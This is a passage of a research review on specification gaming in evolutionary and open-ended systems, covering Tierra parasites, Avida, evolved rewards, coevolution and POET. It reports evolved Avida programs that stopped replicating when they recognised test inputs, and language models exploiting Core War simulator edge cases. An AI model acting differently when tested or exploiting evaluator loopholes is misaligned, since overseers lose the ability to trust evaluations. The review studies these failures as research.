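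Hosts also evolved resistance. When Ray put one 45-instruction parasite between two resistant 79-instruction programs, it reproduced a little before it vanished. With the original program as host, the same parasite survived indefinitely. Ray's captions to a series of images of a full memory describe parasites nearly wiping out the ordinary hosts, then resistant hosts spreading and driving the parasites towards extinction. Resistance did not always last, because in some runs a 51-instruction parasite evolved that could live on the resistant hosts.

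Other programs, called "hyper-parasites", exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, it lost control of its processor, which from then on copied the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove parasites to extinction. Some descendants of the hyper-parasites could reproduce only next to others of their own kind, and 27-instruction "cheaters" then got in between these neighbours and captured their processors.

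Parasites also emerge in systems other than Tierra. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg write that they appear to be inevitable in evolving systems of replicators. In one of Ray's experiments, a parasite seemed to help preserve diversity. Without parasites, a community of 20 sizes of host shrank to the eight smallest. When Ray repeated the experiment with a parasite added, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite.

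Tierra has no fitness function, but Ray's rules for sharing processor time still influenced what evolved. Short programs had the advantage when every turn was the same length. The smallest program to appear had 22 instructions and copied itself almost six times as fast as the original, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger. In one run where Ray gave longer programs disproportionately long turns, programs grew to more than 23,000 instructions.

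### How programs in Avida evaded a test

Avida is a later system in which programs again compete for memory and processor time, but experimenters usually add rewards. *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015) describes the usual setup, in which programs read binary numbers from their environment and earn rewards for writing back the results of certain logical operations. Nine such operations earned rewards in *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014). A rewarded program runs its code faster and therefore replicates faster, but it still has to outreproduce the other programs.

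Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, tried to stop replication rates from improving. Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates and wanted to separate the benefit of performing rewarded tasks from the benefit of being robust to harmful mutations. Each time a mutation arose, the system paused and tested the mutant in an isolated test environment. It deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent.

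Replication rates held steady at first and then began to rise. Ofria eventually realised that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and that the programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers. The filter deleted only mutants that replicated faster than their parents, so it kept programs that seemed not to replicate at all. In the main population, where the inputs were different, these programs replicated at their improved rate.

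Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because programs evolved to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. Suppose 1,000 mutants each perform such a task with probability one half. About 500 will happen to skip it during the test and can then perform it in the main population.

Ofria eventually solved the problem by dropping the separate test. He instead tracked replication rates along each line of descent in the main population and deleted, in real time, any program that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors.

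This is specification gaming, although no program understood that it was in a test. The filter measured a proxy for the replication rate in the main population, and selection preserved any mutation that made the two differ. Avida's ecology made the problem worse because competition for processor time favored mutants that got past the filter. A supporter of the claim could correctly object that the programs exploited Ofria's filter, which was itself a written rule, and not the ecology. But this means that placing a written rule in a competitive world does not protect it from being gamed. Making the test inputs more varied did not solve the problem either. Ofria solved it by measuring replication rates in the main population.

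### Is a parasite gaming anything?

Tierra's parasites were not gaming a specification, although they look like cheats because they reproduce without carrying the code for reproduction. Specification gaming requires a result that the designer intended, and the parasites did not violate any intention of Ray's. Ray hoped for growing diversity and complexity, and told Messenger that "Innovation was the surprising thing."

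Suppose, however, that Ray had wanted programs that could copy themselves unaided. An obvious independent measure would then be whether a program can replicate when it is alone in memory. Ray ran this test, and its results did not affect which programs survived in the main runs. The original program passes and the 45-instruction parasite fails, so the parasite's success would count as gaming. The resistant hosts and the first hyper-parasites pass, but their descendants that depend on neighbours fail.

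By this standard, coevolution in Tierra removed gaming and later brought it back. Resistance to parasites spread because parasites took up memory that the hosts' offspring could have used. Selection also favoured dependence on neighbours, because it allowed programs to become smaller and did not harm the neighbours in this way. Rivals thus suppressed a shortcut when it harmed them, whether or not a designer would have objected to it.

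Specification gaming is defined only relative to something the designer wants, so its absence from an ecology with no intended goal does not show that open-ended environments reduce it. Once the designer wants something, the conditions of survival become a specification and can contain loopholes like any other. For example, an engineer who wanted Tierran programs to sort lists could give extra processor time to programs that output sorted lists, but that rule would be a hand-written evaluator. Coevolving the programs with ever harder lists would still require one, because somebody would have to define a correct answer.

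Even Tierra's reaper relies on a proxy. It counts errors to remove flawed programs, and it can postpone deleting a program that successfully executes either of two difficult instructions. In principle, a program could prolong its life by executing those instructions even if they served no other purpose.

A good reply to the second half of the dilemma is that survival tests everything an organism does throughout its life, so a shortcut that wrecks something essential is fatal. The boat in CoastRunners could catch fire and keep scoring, but an animal that behaved this way would leave few descendants. Survival may therefore be harder to game than a score, provided that survival requires what the designer wants.

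### Goals that evolve

In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, David Ackley and Michael Littman (1991) let evolution supply the reward. Their simulated creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat, predators to avoid and trees to hide in. Each creature inherited two small neural networks. The first scored the creature's situation and stayed fixed throughout its life. The second selected actions, and learning adjusted it to favour actions that raised the score. Creatures that gathered enough energy reproduced, so selection shaped how the first network scored situations without Ackley and Littman specifying it.

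Evolution and learning together produced populations that survived to the end of the simulation more often than either did alone. Ackley and Littman also followed one well-adapted population far beyond the planned end. Early on, the genes for valuing plants changed little, a sign that selection was preserving them. Later generations inherited the habit of approaching plants, and the genes for valuing plants then began to drift. Selection had maintained the goal only while the creatures needed it to learn the right behaviour. An evolved goal can therefore become unreliable without immediately affecting survival.

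*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) lets both inheritance and experience change the reward. The simulated animals, called Ents, live for up to about 200 seconds in a small three-dimensional world, where they eat plants, mate and pick up objects. They all share one policy, which they keep improving through reinforcement learning. Their reward is a weighted sum of seven components. Bailey set the starting weights by hand, including 0.3 for food, 1 for offspring and 0.3 for each coin collected. Pain has a fixed weight of −1.

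Each Ent inherits its weights from its mother, together with a record of how much reward of each kind to expect by a given age. When an Ent gives birth, the algorithm compares her rewards with that record. If she has earned more from coins than expected, her offspring inherit a slightly higher weight for coins and a higher expectation. If she has earned less, they inherit lower values for both. Ents that have more offspring therefore have more influence on the population's future weights.

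Coins are useless to the Ents, and collecting them takes time and energy. In preliminary runs with a fixed policy, populations coped with up to 30 coins every 10 seconds but always collapsed at 50 or more. In the main experiment, the supply rose steadily from 10 coins every 10 seconds to either 107 or 150 over 10,000 seconds. The table shows how many populations survived.

| What could change | Slower rise in coins | Faster rise in coins |
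|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Genes for bodily traits | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learned behaviour | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Genes and learned behaviour | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learned behaviour and reward weights | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| All three | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

All 80 populations with fixed reward weights died out. When the weights could change but the genes could not, most populations survived. The weight for coins fell from 0.3 to about 0.04, while the weights for food and offspring hardly changed. Ents still picked up nearby coins but no longer neglected food or mating to get them.

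Bailey also tried coins that affected the Ents directly. When coins supplied energy and made reproduction more likely, the reward weight on coins rose to its maximum of 1 and all 12 populations survived. When coins were mildly poisonous and the supply rose slowly, 9 of 12 populations abandoned them in time to survive. When the poison was stronger and the supply rose faster, all 12 died out before the reward could change enough to save them.

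This controlled comparison shows that a population can discard a harmful reward without outside help, but it is weaker evidence about specification gaming. Bailey points out that Ents with fixed weights could have earned more reward by collecting fewer coins, living longer and having more offspring, but that the populations collapsed before they learned to do so. The fixed reward may therefore have been adequate and the failure may have come from slow learning, whereas in specification gaming the unwanted behaviour scores well.

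Survival is also not an independent measure here, because only Ents that survive and reproduce pass on their weights. Bailey did not try to optimise for anything else. If a designer had wanted the Ents to collect the coins, the same algorithm would have made the reward useless by cutting its weight almost to zero. The result supports the idea that survival is a demanding test, but only of goals the population must meet to survive.

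Another risk of changing the reward from within is that behaviour might push the weights up simply to make rewards larger. Bailey looked for this in runs with a constant supply of coins and found no systematic increase in the weights, even though most had room to rise. This is possibly because an Ent that spends more time on one activity has less time for others it needs to survive. Bailey leaves open whether a more complex world would offer more opportunities for such hacking.

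### What Habitats selects for

Ents can change only the weights of rewards that Bailey supplied. *Habitats*, the Google DeepMind system from November 2026, evolves pairs of rewards and policies, and its rewards are computer programs that can take many forms. Bolouri and colleagues use two language models to generate them. The Planner examines how well and how differently the current policies perform, chooses up to three parents for each new reward, and describes the behaviour to aim for. The Mutator then writes the code. The physics of each environment and the training method stay fixed.

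In each generation, the system scores every policy under every reward. The invented scores below illustrate this cross-evaluation matrix for three rewards in a simulated cheetah environment.

| | Sprinting reward | Jumping reward | Crawling reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinting policy | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Jumping policy | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Crawling policy | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The sprinting and jumping pairs survive, assuming they beat random play, because each one's policy scores higher on its own reward than any other policy does. The crawling pair does not survive, because the sprinting policy scores higher at crawling than the crawling policy does. In the experiments' card-handling environment, for example, a policy trained on an arithmetic puzzle displaced the specialists for four simpler rewards, and the Planner and Mutator then filled the population with new ones.

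Bolouri and colleagues measured diversity by rescaling each column to run from 0 to 1 and then comparing the policies' rows. Two policies with identical rows have a distance of 0, and two that never score under the same reward have a distance of 1. The final populations had a mean distance of 0.38 across four environments, compared with 0.22 for a version without the Planner and 0.16 for a version that wrote each reward without using parents.

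These figures come from only three random seeds per environment, and the runs varied a lot. Final diversity on the card task was 0.67 (standard deviation 0.20) with the Planner and 0.39 (standard deviation 0.27) without it. Each population's diversity also depends on its own rewards, so the scale differs between populations. The tests of reuse on ten outside tasks avoid this problem.

Diversity and reuse do not show whether a policy gamed its reward. Both comparison versions also used the same survival rule as the full system, so the experiment did not compare evolving rewards with a fixed reward during evolution. This rule may favour rewards with easy loopholes, because it selects for rewards that a policy can learn quickly and that no other policy in the population satisfies better.

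Suppose the sprinting policy in the table earns its 0.9 by exploiting a bug in the physics. A policy that runs without exploiting the bug and scores 0.8 cannot displace it. Only a higher-scoring policy can, and that policy might exploit the same bug more efficiently. A reward for a difficult skill could disappear because no policy learns the skill within the training budget. The requirement to beat random play rules out only trivial rewards, such as one that gives every policy the same score. Competition between pairs therefore selects for high scores on rewards as written, much as ordinary training does.

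Researchers could check how often this happens. The Mutator is instructed to explain each reward's behavioural objective in code comments. People who had no part in selecting the rewards could watch the surviving policies and judge whether their behaviour matched the comments. Bolouri and colleagues describe some apparent matches, including a cheetah that learned to gallop backwards as the Planner had specified, but they do not report a rate. The main experiments trained each physics-based policy for only 100,000 steps, and exploits that take a lot of practice might not appear in runs that short. A fair test would need runs as long as those in a later check, which used 10 million to 50 million steps.

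### Traps and cuckoos

Natural selection has shaped goals in rich ecologies for far longer than any simulation has run. It has left animals with drives, such as hunger or attraction to certain sights and sounds, that tended to produce offspring in the conditions where the drives evolved. Nobody intended this result, so animals can game a specification only by analogy, with reproduction in place of the designer's goal.

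An evolutionary trap occurs when a change in the environment causes a formerly reliable cue to lead animals into a harmful choice. Mayflies, for instance, need to lay their eggs in water, which they recognise by the horizontally polarised light it reflects. György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics (1998), in *Why Do Mayflies Lay Their Eggs En Masse on Dry Asphalt Roads?*, observed mayflies mating above roads and laying eggs on them, where the eggs cannot survive. They measured the light reflected by asphalt and found that it is polarised in the same way. In choice experiments, the insects were drawn to test surfaces that polarised light strongly.

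Dark, smooth asphalt can polarise light more strongly than water does, which makes it a supernormal stimulus, one that triggers a stronger response than the natural object. The mayfly's mistaking asphalt for water resembles goal misgeneralization, since the cue worked where it evolved and failed on a new surface. A long history in a complex ecology did not prepare mayflies for roads, because there were no roads in the environment where they evolved.

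Cuckoos exploit a drive in a host species that is still evolving. They lay their eggs in the nests of smaller birds such as reed warblers, which then raise the cuckoo chick. Nicholas Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble (1998), in *Nestling Cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, Exploit Hosts with Begging Calls That Mimic a Brood*, investigated how a single chick gets its hosts to bring as much food as they would to a whole brood of their own. Size alone did not explain this, because the warblers brought less food to a blackbird or song thrush chick of similar size. When the researchers played a cuckoo's rapid begging calls through a loudspeaker beside a blackbird chick, the warblers fed it at the rate they would feed a cuckoo. Recordings of a whole brood of reed warblers had the same effect.

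This is closer to specification gaming, because the parents use begging as a proxy for how much food their young need, and the cuckoo produces the signal of a full brood without being one of their young. Coevolution has led reed warblers to reject some eggs that look unlike their own, but it has also given cuckoos eggs that resemble the warblers'. The feeding rule remains exploitable, probably because it works well in the many nests without a cuckoo. A warbler that ignored rapid begging would waste less food on cuckoos, but it would also underfeed its own larger broods.

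## Controlled comparisons in evolutionary computation

Evolution cannot change what counts as a correctly sorted list, so researchers can evolve some sorting programs against changing tests and others against ordinary tests, then judge both groups by that standard. Most such comparisons aimed to find good solutions faster and did not count cases of gaming. They are still relevant to specification gaming because tests are a proxy for the problem. A program that passes its training tests without solving the problem has overfitted to them, which is a mild form of specification gaming.

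### Sorting networks and their parasites

Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, evolved sorting networks. A sorting network is a list of comparisons chosen in advance. Each comparison swaps the values in two positions if they are in the wrong order. One network for three values compares positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. Given 3, 1, 2, its first comparison produces 1, 3, 2 and its second produces 1, 2, 3. The aim is to sort every possible input with as few comparisons as possible.

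A sorting network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort any values, so a three-position network needs only eight tests. If a designer drops the last of its three comparisons, the network still sorts seven of the eight sequences but turns 1, 1, 0 into 1, 0, 1. The faulty network would get a perfect score on a fixed set of tests that omitted that sequence.

Hillis worked on sorting networks with 16 inputs, for which there are 65,536 possible sequences of zeros and ones. Human designers had reduced the number of comparisons from 65 in 1962 to 60 in 1969. Hillis evolved 65,536 networks on a grid, where they mated with their neighbours, and started them with 32 comparisons that most of the best human designs share. Each network's score was the proportion of a random sample of sequences that it sorted, and the better half of the population reproduced. The best network from these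 runs used 65 comparisons.

Hillis then added a second population, the parasites. Each parasite was a group of 10 to 20 test sequences, and it scored a point for each sequence that the network at the same place on the grid failed to sort. The networks' scores now depended on these tests. The best network evolved with parasites used 61 comparisons, one more than the best human design.

Hillis gives two reasons for the improvement. First, parasites kept any imperfect design from dominating for long, because a flaw shared by many networks became a target. Without parasites, a few decent designs took over the grid and further progress usually stopped. Second, parasites made testing more efficient, because random tests were soon too easy to separate good networks from better ones. A network that failed on 100 of the 65,536 sequences would pass 20 random tests about 97 percent of the time, but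 a parasite containing any of those 100 sequences would always reveal the flaw.

Both reasons concern the quality of the search. The runs without parasites produced longer networks that sorted correctly, not networks that cheated their tests. Hillis remarks that runs with parasites did consistently better and faster, but reports only the best network from each method, so the size of the typical advantage is unknown.

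### Few tests, many tests and evolving tests

Pagie and Hogeweg (1997) separated two things that Hillis had changed together, the number of tests and how they were chosen. They evolved formulas to match the target function 1/(1 + x⁻⁴) + 1/(1 + y⁻⁴) on a grid of 676 points. One method scored the formulas on all 676 points. Another scored them on nine points drawn at random in each generation. The third used nine points from a neighbouring population of test points, which evolved towards places where the formulas had large errors.

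Williams (2004), in *An Examination of Coevolutionary Learning*, repeated the experiment with more runs and two additional methods. A run succeeded if it produced a formula that was within 0.01 of the target at all 676 points and lasted for 50 generations.

| How each formula was scored | Successes in the original | Successes in Williams's replication |
|---|---|---|
| All 676 points | 0 of 20 | 0 of 50 |
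| Nine random points | 7 of 20 | 7 of 50 |
| Nine evolving points nearby | 9 of 20 | 39 of 50 |
| All 2,500 evolving points | not tried | 26 of 50 |
| All 676 points, with more credit for points that few formulas matched | not tried | 6 of 50 |

Runs with the fixed objective used about 75 times as many tests per formula as the nine-point methods, and none succeeded. Overfitting alone can't explain the failures, because the formulas did not match even the points they were trained on. Pagie and Hogeweg argued that a formula scored on a few points can get worse in one region while it improves in another, and that scoring on every point discourages such intermediate steps.

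They also found some evidence of overfitting. When they tested the programs on a much denser set of points, those evolved with sparse tests generalised better than those evolved on the complete set. The denser set is an independent measure, so this result supports the claim.

It is less clear that the test points needed to adapt. In the original experiment, random points did nearly as well as evolving ones, which suggests that scoring on a few changing points was enough. In the replication, Williams found a much larger advantage for evolving points, which succeeded 39 times compared with 7 for random points. Part of the difference comes from Williams starting the test points in random places instead of all in one place. With the original starting point, coevolution succeeded about as often as it had in the original experiment. Williams could not explain why random points did worse in the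 replication, but chance may be part of the reason, since the original experiment had only 20 runs.

Williams's data also allow a rough check on whether adaptive tests made the successes more genuine. Some successful formulas were exact, apart from rounding error, and others were approximations that stayed within the tolerance at the 676 points. With evolving points nearby, 25 of the 39 successes (64 percent) were exact, compared with 5 of 7 (71 percent) with random points. Adaptive tests made success more likely, but there is no sign that they made successful formulas more likely to be exact. Seven successes are too few for a firm conclusion.

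### A shortcut that evolving tests defeated

The best evidence about gaming comes from a task for cellular automata, the grids of cells that Davis's agents also inhabited. In this task the grid is a ring of 149 cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a rule sets each cell's next state based on its current state and those of the three cells on either side. The ring should end up as all 1s if 1s were in the majority at the start, and as all 0s otherwise. This is hard because the majority depends on the whole ring, but each cell's update depends on only seven cells.

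Evolution tends to find three kinds of strategy. The crudest always gives the same answer and is right half the time. A block-expanding strategy answers 0 unless the ring contains a long enough block of 1s, usually seven or more, which then spreads round it (or the reverse, with 0s). Rings with many 1s are more likely to contain such a block, so this strategy works fairly often. The best, called particle strategies, send patterns along the ring that carry information between distant regions.

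Block expansion is a shortcut that exploits the training tests, which usually include rings with every proportion of 1s. Many of these rings have an obvious majority, so the shortcut scores well. The independent measure sets each cell by coin flip, so a ring nearly always has between 62 and 87 1s. On these harder cases, block expansion is right only 55 to 72 percent of the time.

Pagie and Mitchell, in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, ran 100 simulations with test rings that evolved and 100 with random rings redrawn each generation. The comparison is unusually fair because everything else was the same, including the number of tests. Particle strategies appeared in 86 runs with evolving tests and 2 with random tests. Nearly all the other runs got no further than block expansion.

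Pagie and Mitchell also found that while block-expanding rules dominated, the test rings evolved "deceptive blocks", such as a run of 1s in a ring made up mostly of 0s. Rules that relied on blocks then failed, and rules without this weakness took over. As a check, they let evolution choose only the proportion of 1s in each ring and filled in the cells at random, so that deceptive blocks could not evolve. The number of successful runs fell from 86 to 23. Most of the benefit therefore depended on tests that could evolve to defeat the shortcut, although adjusting the difficulty also helped.

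The winning rules also had a weakness. On the independent measure, the best particle rules averaged 0.76 when the full rings evolved and 0.80 when only the proportions did. Pagie and Mitchell suggest that the first group generalized less well because it had adapted to the peculiar rings it was repeatedly tested on. The averages cover 86 and 23 successful runs respectively, so the smaller group may instead have contained a larger share of lucky runs. If Pagie and Mitchell are right, evolving the tests replaced one kind of overfitting with a milder one.

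Juillé and Pollack (1998), in *Coevolutionary Learning*, had earlier reported a large improvement on the same task, with rules that reached an accuracy of about 0.86. They attributed this success to coevolution. Their method also used resource sharing, in which all the rules that classify a ring correctly split the credit for it. If 100 rules get a ring right, each earns 0.01, and if only two do, each earns 0.5. This rewards rules for solving cases that others miss.

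In *Resource Sharing and Coevolution in Evolving Cellular Automata*, Werfel, Mitchell and Crutchfield reran the experiment with the same settings, 50 times for each version, to separate the effects of resource sharing and coevolution. The table gives the percentage of runs in which at least one rule reached each level of accuracy on the independent measure.

| Version | At least 0.70 | At least 0.80 |
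|---|---|---|
| Neither technique | 29% | 6% |
| Resource sharing only | 43% | 10% |
| Resource sharing and coevolution | 47% | 27% |

Werfel and colleagues concluded that resource sharing was the key technique because it accounted for most of the gain at 0.70. They did not rerun coevolution alone, because a somewhat different version had never reached 0.70 in earlier work, a worse result than using neither technique. Coevolution made a noticeable difference at 0.80, which about 13 runs reached with it and 5 without it. It seems to have helped a population that resource sharing was already keeping diverse. This was again a benefit to the search, and the experiment did not measure whether the rules' training scores had become more reliable.

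All these experiments used fixed marking while the tests changed. The correct order of a list does not depend on which parasites evolve, so a parasite could score only by exposing a real mistake. If the marking had been wrong for some inputs, parasites would have concentrated on those inputs, much as the adversary kept presenting the mouse with mazes that contained sponges. The protection against shortcuts came from combining adaptive tests with marking that was already correct.

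### Failures that relative fitness hides

The version of coevolution that never reached 0.70 comes from Jan Paredis's *Coevolving Cellular Automata: Be Aware of the Red Queen* (1997). As Pagie and Mitchell describe it, test rings with mostly 0s took over the population, and rules that always answered 0 classified them perfectly. Rings with mostly 1s then spread because they defeated those rules, and rules that always answered 1 replaced them. The populations kept alternating without evolving rules that compared the number of 0s with the number of 1s.

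For part of each cycle, a rule that ignored its input could have a nearly perfect training score but an accuracy of only 0.5 on the independent measure. This large gap between score and intention arose in a system whose objective kept changing. Paredis avoided the problem by replacing the evolving rings with random ones.

Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, study failures of coevolution in games so simple that the players are just numbers. This makes it easy to compare a player's relative fitness with an external measure of how good it is, and to work through small examples by hand.

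Disengagement occurs when every member of one coevolving population beats every member of the other, so selection cannot favor better players over worse ones in either. For example, in a game where the higher number wins, a population containing 30, 31 and 32 wins every contest against one containing 10, 12 and 14. If most mutations lower a number, just as most random changes to a working program do harm, the first population may drift down to 15 and still win every contest. The second population is under no selection pressure to improve either, since 14 scores no better than 10.

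Cycling can occur when players have more than one quality. Suppose each player is a pair of numbers, and a contest compares only the number on which the two players differ least, with the higher value winning. The player (1, 6) beats (4, 5), because their second numbers are closer and 6 is more than 5. The player (2, 4) beats (1, 6), because their first numbers are closer and 2 is more than 1. A population that moves from (4, 5) to (1, 6) to (2, 4) beats its predecessor at each step but ends up lower on both numbers than when it started. It may well return next to (4, 5), which beats (2, 4).

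In the third failure, overspecialisation, a player becomes very good at what its current opponents test and loses its other abilities. Suppose a player is compared with an opponent only in the position of the opponent's larger number. Against the opponents (20, 1) and (21, 2), only the first number matters, so (22, 9) and (23, 0) both win every time, and selection does nothing to preserve the 9. If the population drifts to (23, 0), it keeps winning until it meets an opponent such as (1, 5), which (22, 9) would have beaten.

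Competitors can also stop improving because easy play benefits both sides. In 1998, Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack analysed such outcomes, which they called mediocre stable states. For example, two chess programs might learn to exchange pieces until neither can win. If a draw is worth half a point, each averages 0.5 points per game. A mutant that plays for a win but is not yet good at it might win 30 percent of its games, draw 30 percent and lose 40 percent, averaging 0.45. Selection removes the mutant, so neither side learns to attack.

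Of these failures, the mediocre stable state is the most like specification gaming, because the programs keep a respectable score by avoiding the skill the contest was supposed to develop. They do this without agreement or intention whenever the first steps towards better play lower their scores.

*Tracking the Red Queen*, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller's 1995 study of simulated pursuit and evasion, proposed ways to detect such problems. It combined genetic data, which show whether a population is still changing, with tests of behaviour. The most useful behavioural test is to save the best individual from each generation and play the current best against its opponents' ancestors. A population that is improving should beat old opponents as well as new ones. In the cycling example, (2, 4) beats its most recent ancestor but loses to the one before, which reveals the cycle.

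How well the method works depends on the collection of ancestors. If all the earlier opponents were strong in the first number, (23, 0) would beat every one of them and look like steady progress. The method also measures success only at the game as written, so boats that circled ever more efficiently in the lagoon would pass.

### Archives, gentler tests and generalists

If a population loses the ability to beat old opponents, an obvious remedy is to keep those opponents in an archive and continue training against them. In the cycling example, a player that had to do well against both (4, 5) and (1, 6) could not advance by losing to one of them. In the overspecialisation example, an archive containing (1, 5) would penalise (23, 0). But an archive cannot supply an opponent that never evolved, and training against it takes more computation as it grows.

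Another difficulty is how to combine the results. *The challenge of accurate evaluation* warns that opponents that merely change over time do not guarantee overall progress, and describes Pareto-coevolution, which treats each opponent as a separate dimension of performance. One player counts as better than another only if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. None of the three players in the cycle is better than another by this test, so an algorithm using it would keep all three. This prevents forgetting, but it doesn't reveal that (4, 5) is higher than (2, 4) on both numbers, because the contest results don't contain that information.

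Another remedy for disengagement is to make tests less severe. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) takes its idea from parasites that do better by leaving their hosts alive. The algorithm might give the highest score to a test that three-quarters of learners fail, rather than one that all of them fail. Learners' scores then still differ, so selection can favor the better ones. The method helped in a simple model, and its results on sorting networks suggested that it could help with practical problems. *Caring versus Sharing* found that the method avoided disengagement by preserving these differences, and that it behaved quite differently from resource sharing.

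Pagie and Mitchell's successful experiment on cellular automata had a similar safeguard. A test ring scored zero unless the rule misclassified it, in which case its score was the distance between its proportion of 1s and one half. A misclassified ring with 60 percent 1s scored 0.1, while one with 75 ones out of 149 scored only about 0.003. This kept the tests from becoming nearly impossible, but it also means a person wrote an important part of the adaptive objective. Such a formula can be wrong, for instance by eliminating difficult tests that the learners need.

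The third remedy, selecting directly for general ability, is usually tested in a chase between robots. In 1998 Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano evolved predators and prey with a simple score. The predator got 1 for catching the prey and 0 otherwise, and the prey got the reverse. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) summarises their conclusion that such coevolution does not guarantee continuous improvement, because the populations can cycle between strategies.

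*Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) returns to this problem with a "generalist" algorithm, designed to discard changes that help against current opponents but hurt performance against others. Populations of 80 predators and 80 prey evolved for 150,000 generations. Their average scores stayed fairly stable because improvements on one side mostly cancelled improvements on the other. Every 10,000 generations, the researchers tested both sides against opponents from earlier and later stages of the run.

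Later robots did better against past opponents, and they generally did better than their ancestors against opponents from later generations. The second result is more convincing because a predator from generation 50,000 cannot have adapted to the prey of generation 100,000. Its success against them reflects a more general ability. However, the test counts catches by any means, as the training score did.

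### Warriors written by a language model

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) combines an archive of opponents with mutations written by a language model. Its programs, called warriors, play Core War, a programming game from 1984. Two or more warriors share a circular memory of 8,000 cells and take turns executing one instruction each, and the last one running wins. Code and data occupy the same memory, so a warrior can overwrite its rivals. A common attack is to put a process-ending instruction where the opponent is about to execute it.

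Warriors score higher by surviving longer and by eliminating rivals. In a two-warrior contest, the game divides two points evenly across 80,000 steps, and the warriors still alive at each step split that step's portion equally. A warrior that eliminates its opponent halfway through gets 0.5 for the first half and 1 for the second, a total of 1.5, while the opponent gets 0.5. If both survive to the end, they tie with 1 each.

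Kumar and colleagues first tested fixed targets by evolving a separate opponent for each of 294 human-written warriors, using 1,000 steps of mutation and selection with the language model GPT-4.1 mini. Warriors that the model wrote without evolution beat an average of 1.7 percent of the human warriors. The evolved warriors collectively beat or tied 96.3 percent of them, but individually beat or tied an average of 27.9 percent.

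The warriors covered 96.3 percent of the field as a set but only 27.9 percent individually, mostly because of overfitting. Each had evolved against one opponent, and its strategy often failed against others. This makes the method a poor way to produce a single good warrior.

In the full method, the first round evolves a warrior to defeat a starting opponent, and each later round evolves a new one to defeat the champions of earlier rounds. Kumar and colleagues did 96 runs from different human-written starting warriors, and varied how many past champions each round included. They then tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors that had not been used to select them.

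Over the rounds, champions beat or tied with a larger share of human-designed warriors on average, whether training included only the latest champion or as many as ten. Changing the opponent therefore made warriors more general even without a long archive. A longer archive most clearly reduced cycling. Kumar and colleagues counted trios of champions that beat one another as in rock, paper, scissors, and found 77 percent fewer with an archive of ten champions than with an archive of one.

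One evolved warrior beat 80.13 percent of the human designs and beat or tied with 84.54 percent. Kumar and colleagues picked that warrior to illustrate strong performance, so its results are not comparable with the 27.9 percent average for a fixed target. The rising average is better evidence, but a champion from a later round has benefited from more computation than one from the first. A fairer comparison would give the fixed-target runs the same total number of steps. More optimisation against one opponent would probably not have made the specialists much more general, but the experiment did not test this.

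The objective also changed less from round to round as the archive grew. A new champion is the only opponent in the first round but one of ten by the tenth, so each addition alters the contest less. As expected, the warriors' behaviour changed more slowly in later rounds. More surprisingly, warriors from separate runs became more alike in how they performed against the human designs, although their code stayed just as varied. This convergence was weak and visible only across many runs. Kumar and colleagues interpret it as pressure towards a single general-purpose way of playing. Such pressure would help produce a robust warrior, but it falls short of open-endedness.

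These results show that changing opponents can reduce overfitting to any one of them, as measured outside the training loop. They are less reassuring about loopholes in the game itself. Kumar and colleagues had to add code around the Core War simulator to handle edge cases that language models exploited, such as exponential growth that produced extremely large integers. An archive of rival warriors could not have fixed these faults.

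## Reinforcement learning in environments that adapt to the learner

In unsupervised environment design, reinforcement learning's counterpart to Hillis's parasites, an algorithm keeps choosing or building training environments to suit the current learner. Researchers usually compare it with domain randomization, which draws environments from a fixed distribution regardless of how much the learner improves. The reward function normally stays the same in both, so the comparison shows the effect of adapting the tasks without changing the evaluator.

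### Obstacle courses that change with the walker

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, trained simulated two-legged walkers on courses with stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground. Each course has its own walker, controlled by a small neural network. The algorithm, POET, starts with one flat course and one untrained walker, then repeats three steps:

1. It makes randomly altered copies of courses on which the walker already scores at least 200, for example with higher stumps or wider gaps. A copy inherits the original course's walker, and POET discards the copy if that walker scores below 50 or above 300 on it, since the new course is then too hard or too easy. It gives priority to unfamiliar courses and removes the oldest when there are more than 20.
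2. It trains each walker on its own course.
3. It tries walkers out on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over. This happened in about half of the trials.

In one run, the walker on the flat course learned to shuffle forward without fully standing up. POET then added small stumps to a copy of the course, which tripped the crouching walker until it learned to stand and jump. POET transferred the upright walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349. With the same amount of training on flat ground alone, the crouching walker never learned to stand and scored only 309.

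Wang and colleagues also trained new walkers directly on hard courses that POET had created and solved. A course counted as solved if the walker reached the end with a score of at least 230. The best of five direct attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on a course with high stumps. These walkers stopped at the first serious obstacle. One lowered a foot into a gap and balanced there until time ran out.

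Stopping makes sense because the reward gives points for moving forward and subtracts 100 for a fall. Suppose a walker has 20 points when it reaches a gap, and would finish with 250 if it got across or −80 if it fell. Trying to cross has a higher expected score than stopping only if the walker succeeds more than about 30 percent of the time, and a walker that has never jumped will not succeed that often.

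Finishing the course scores far more than stopping, so the reward is deceptive in Lehman and Stanley's sense. Walkers that stopped were stuck at a local optimum rather than exploiting a loophole in the reward, although the behavior looks like specification gaming. POET helped them escape it.

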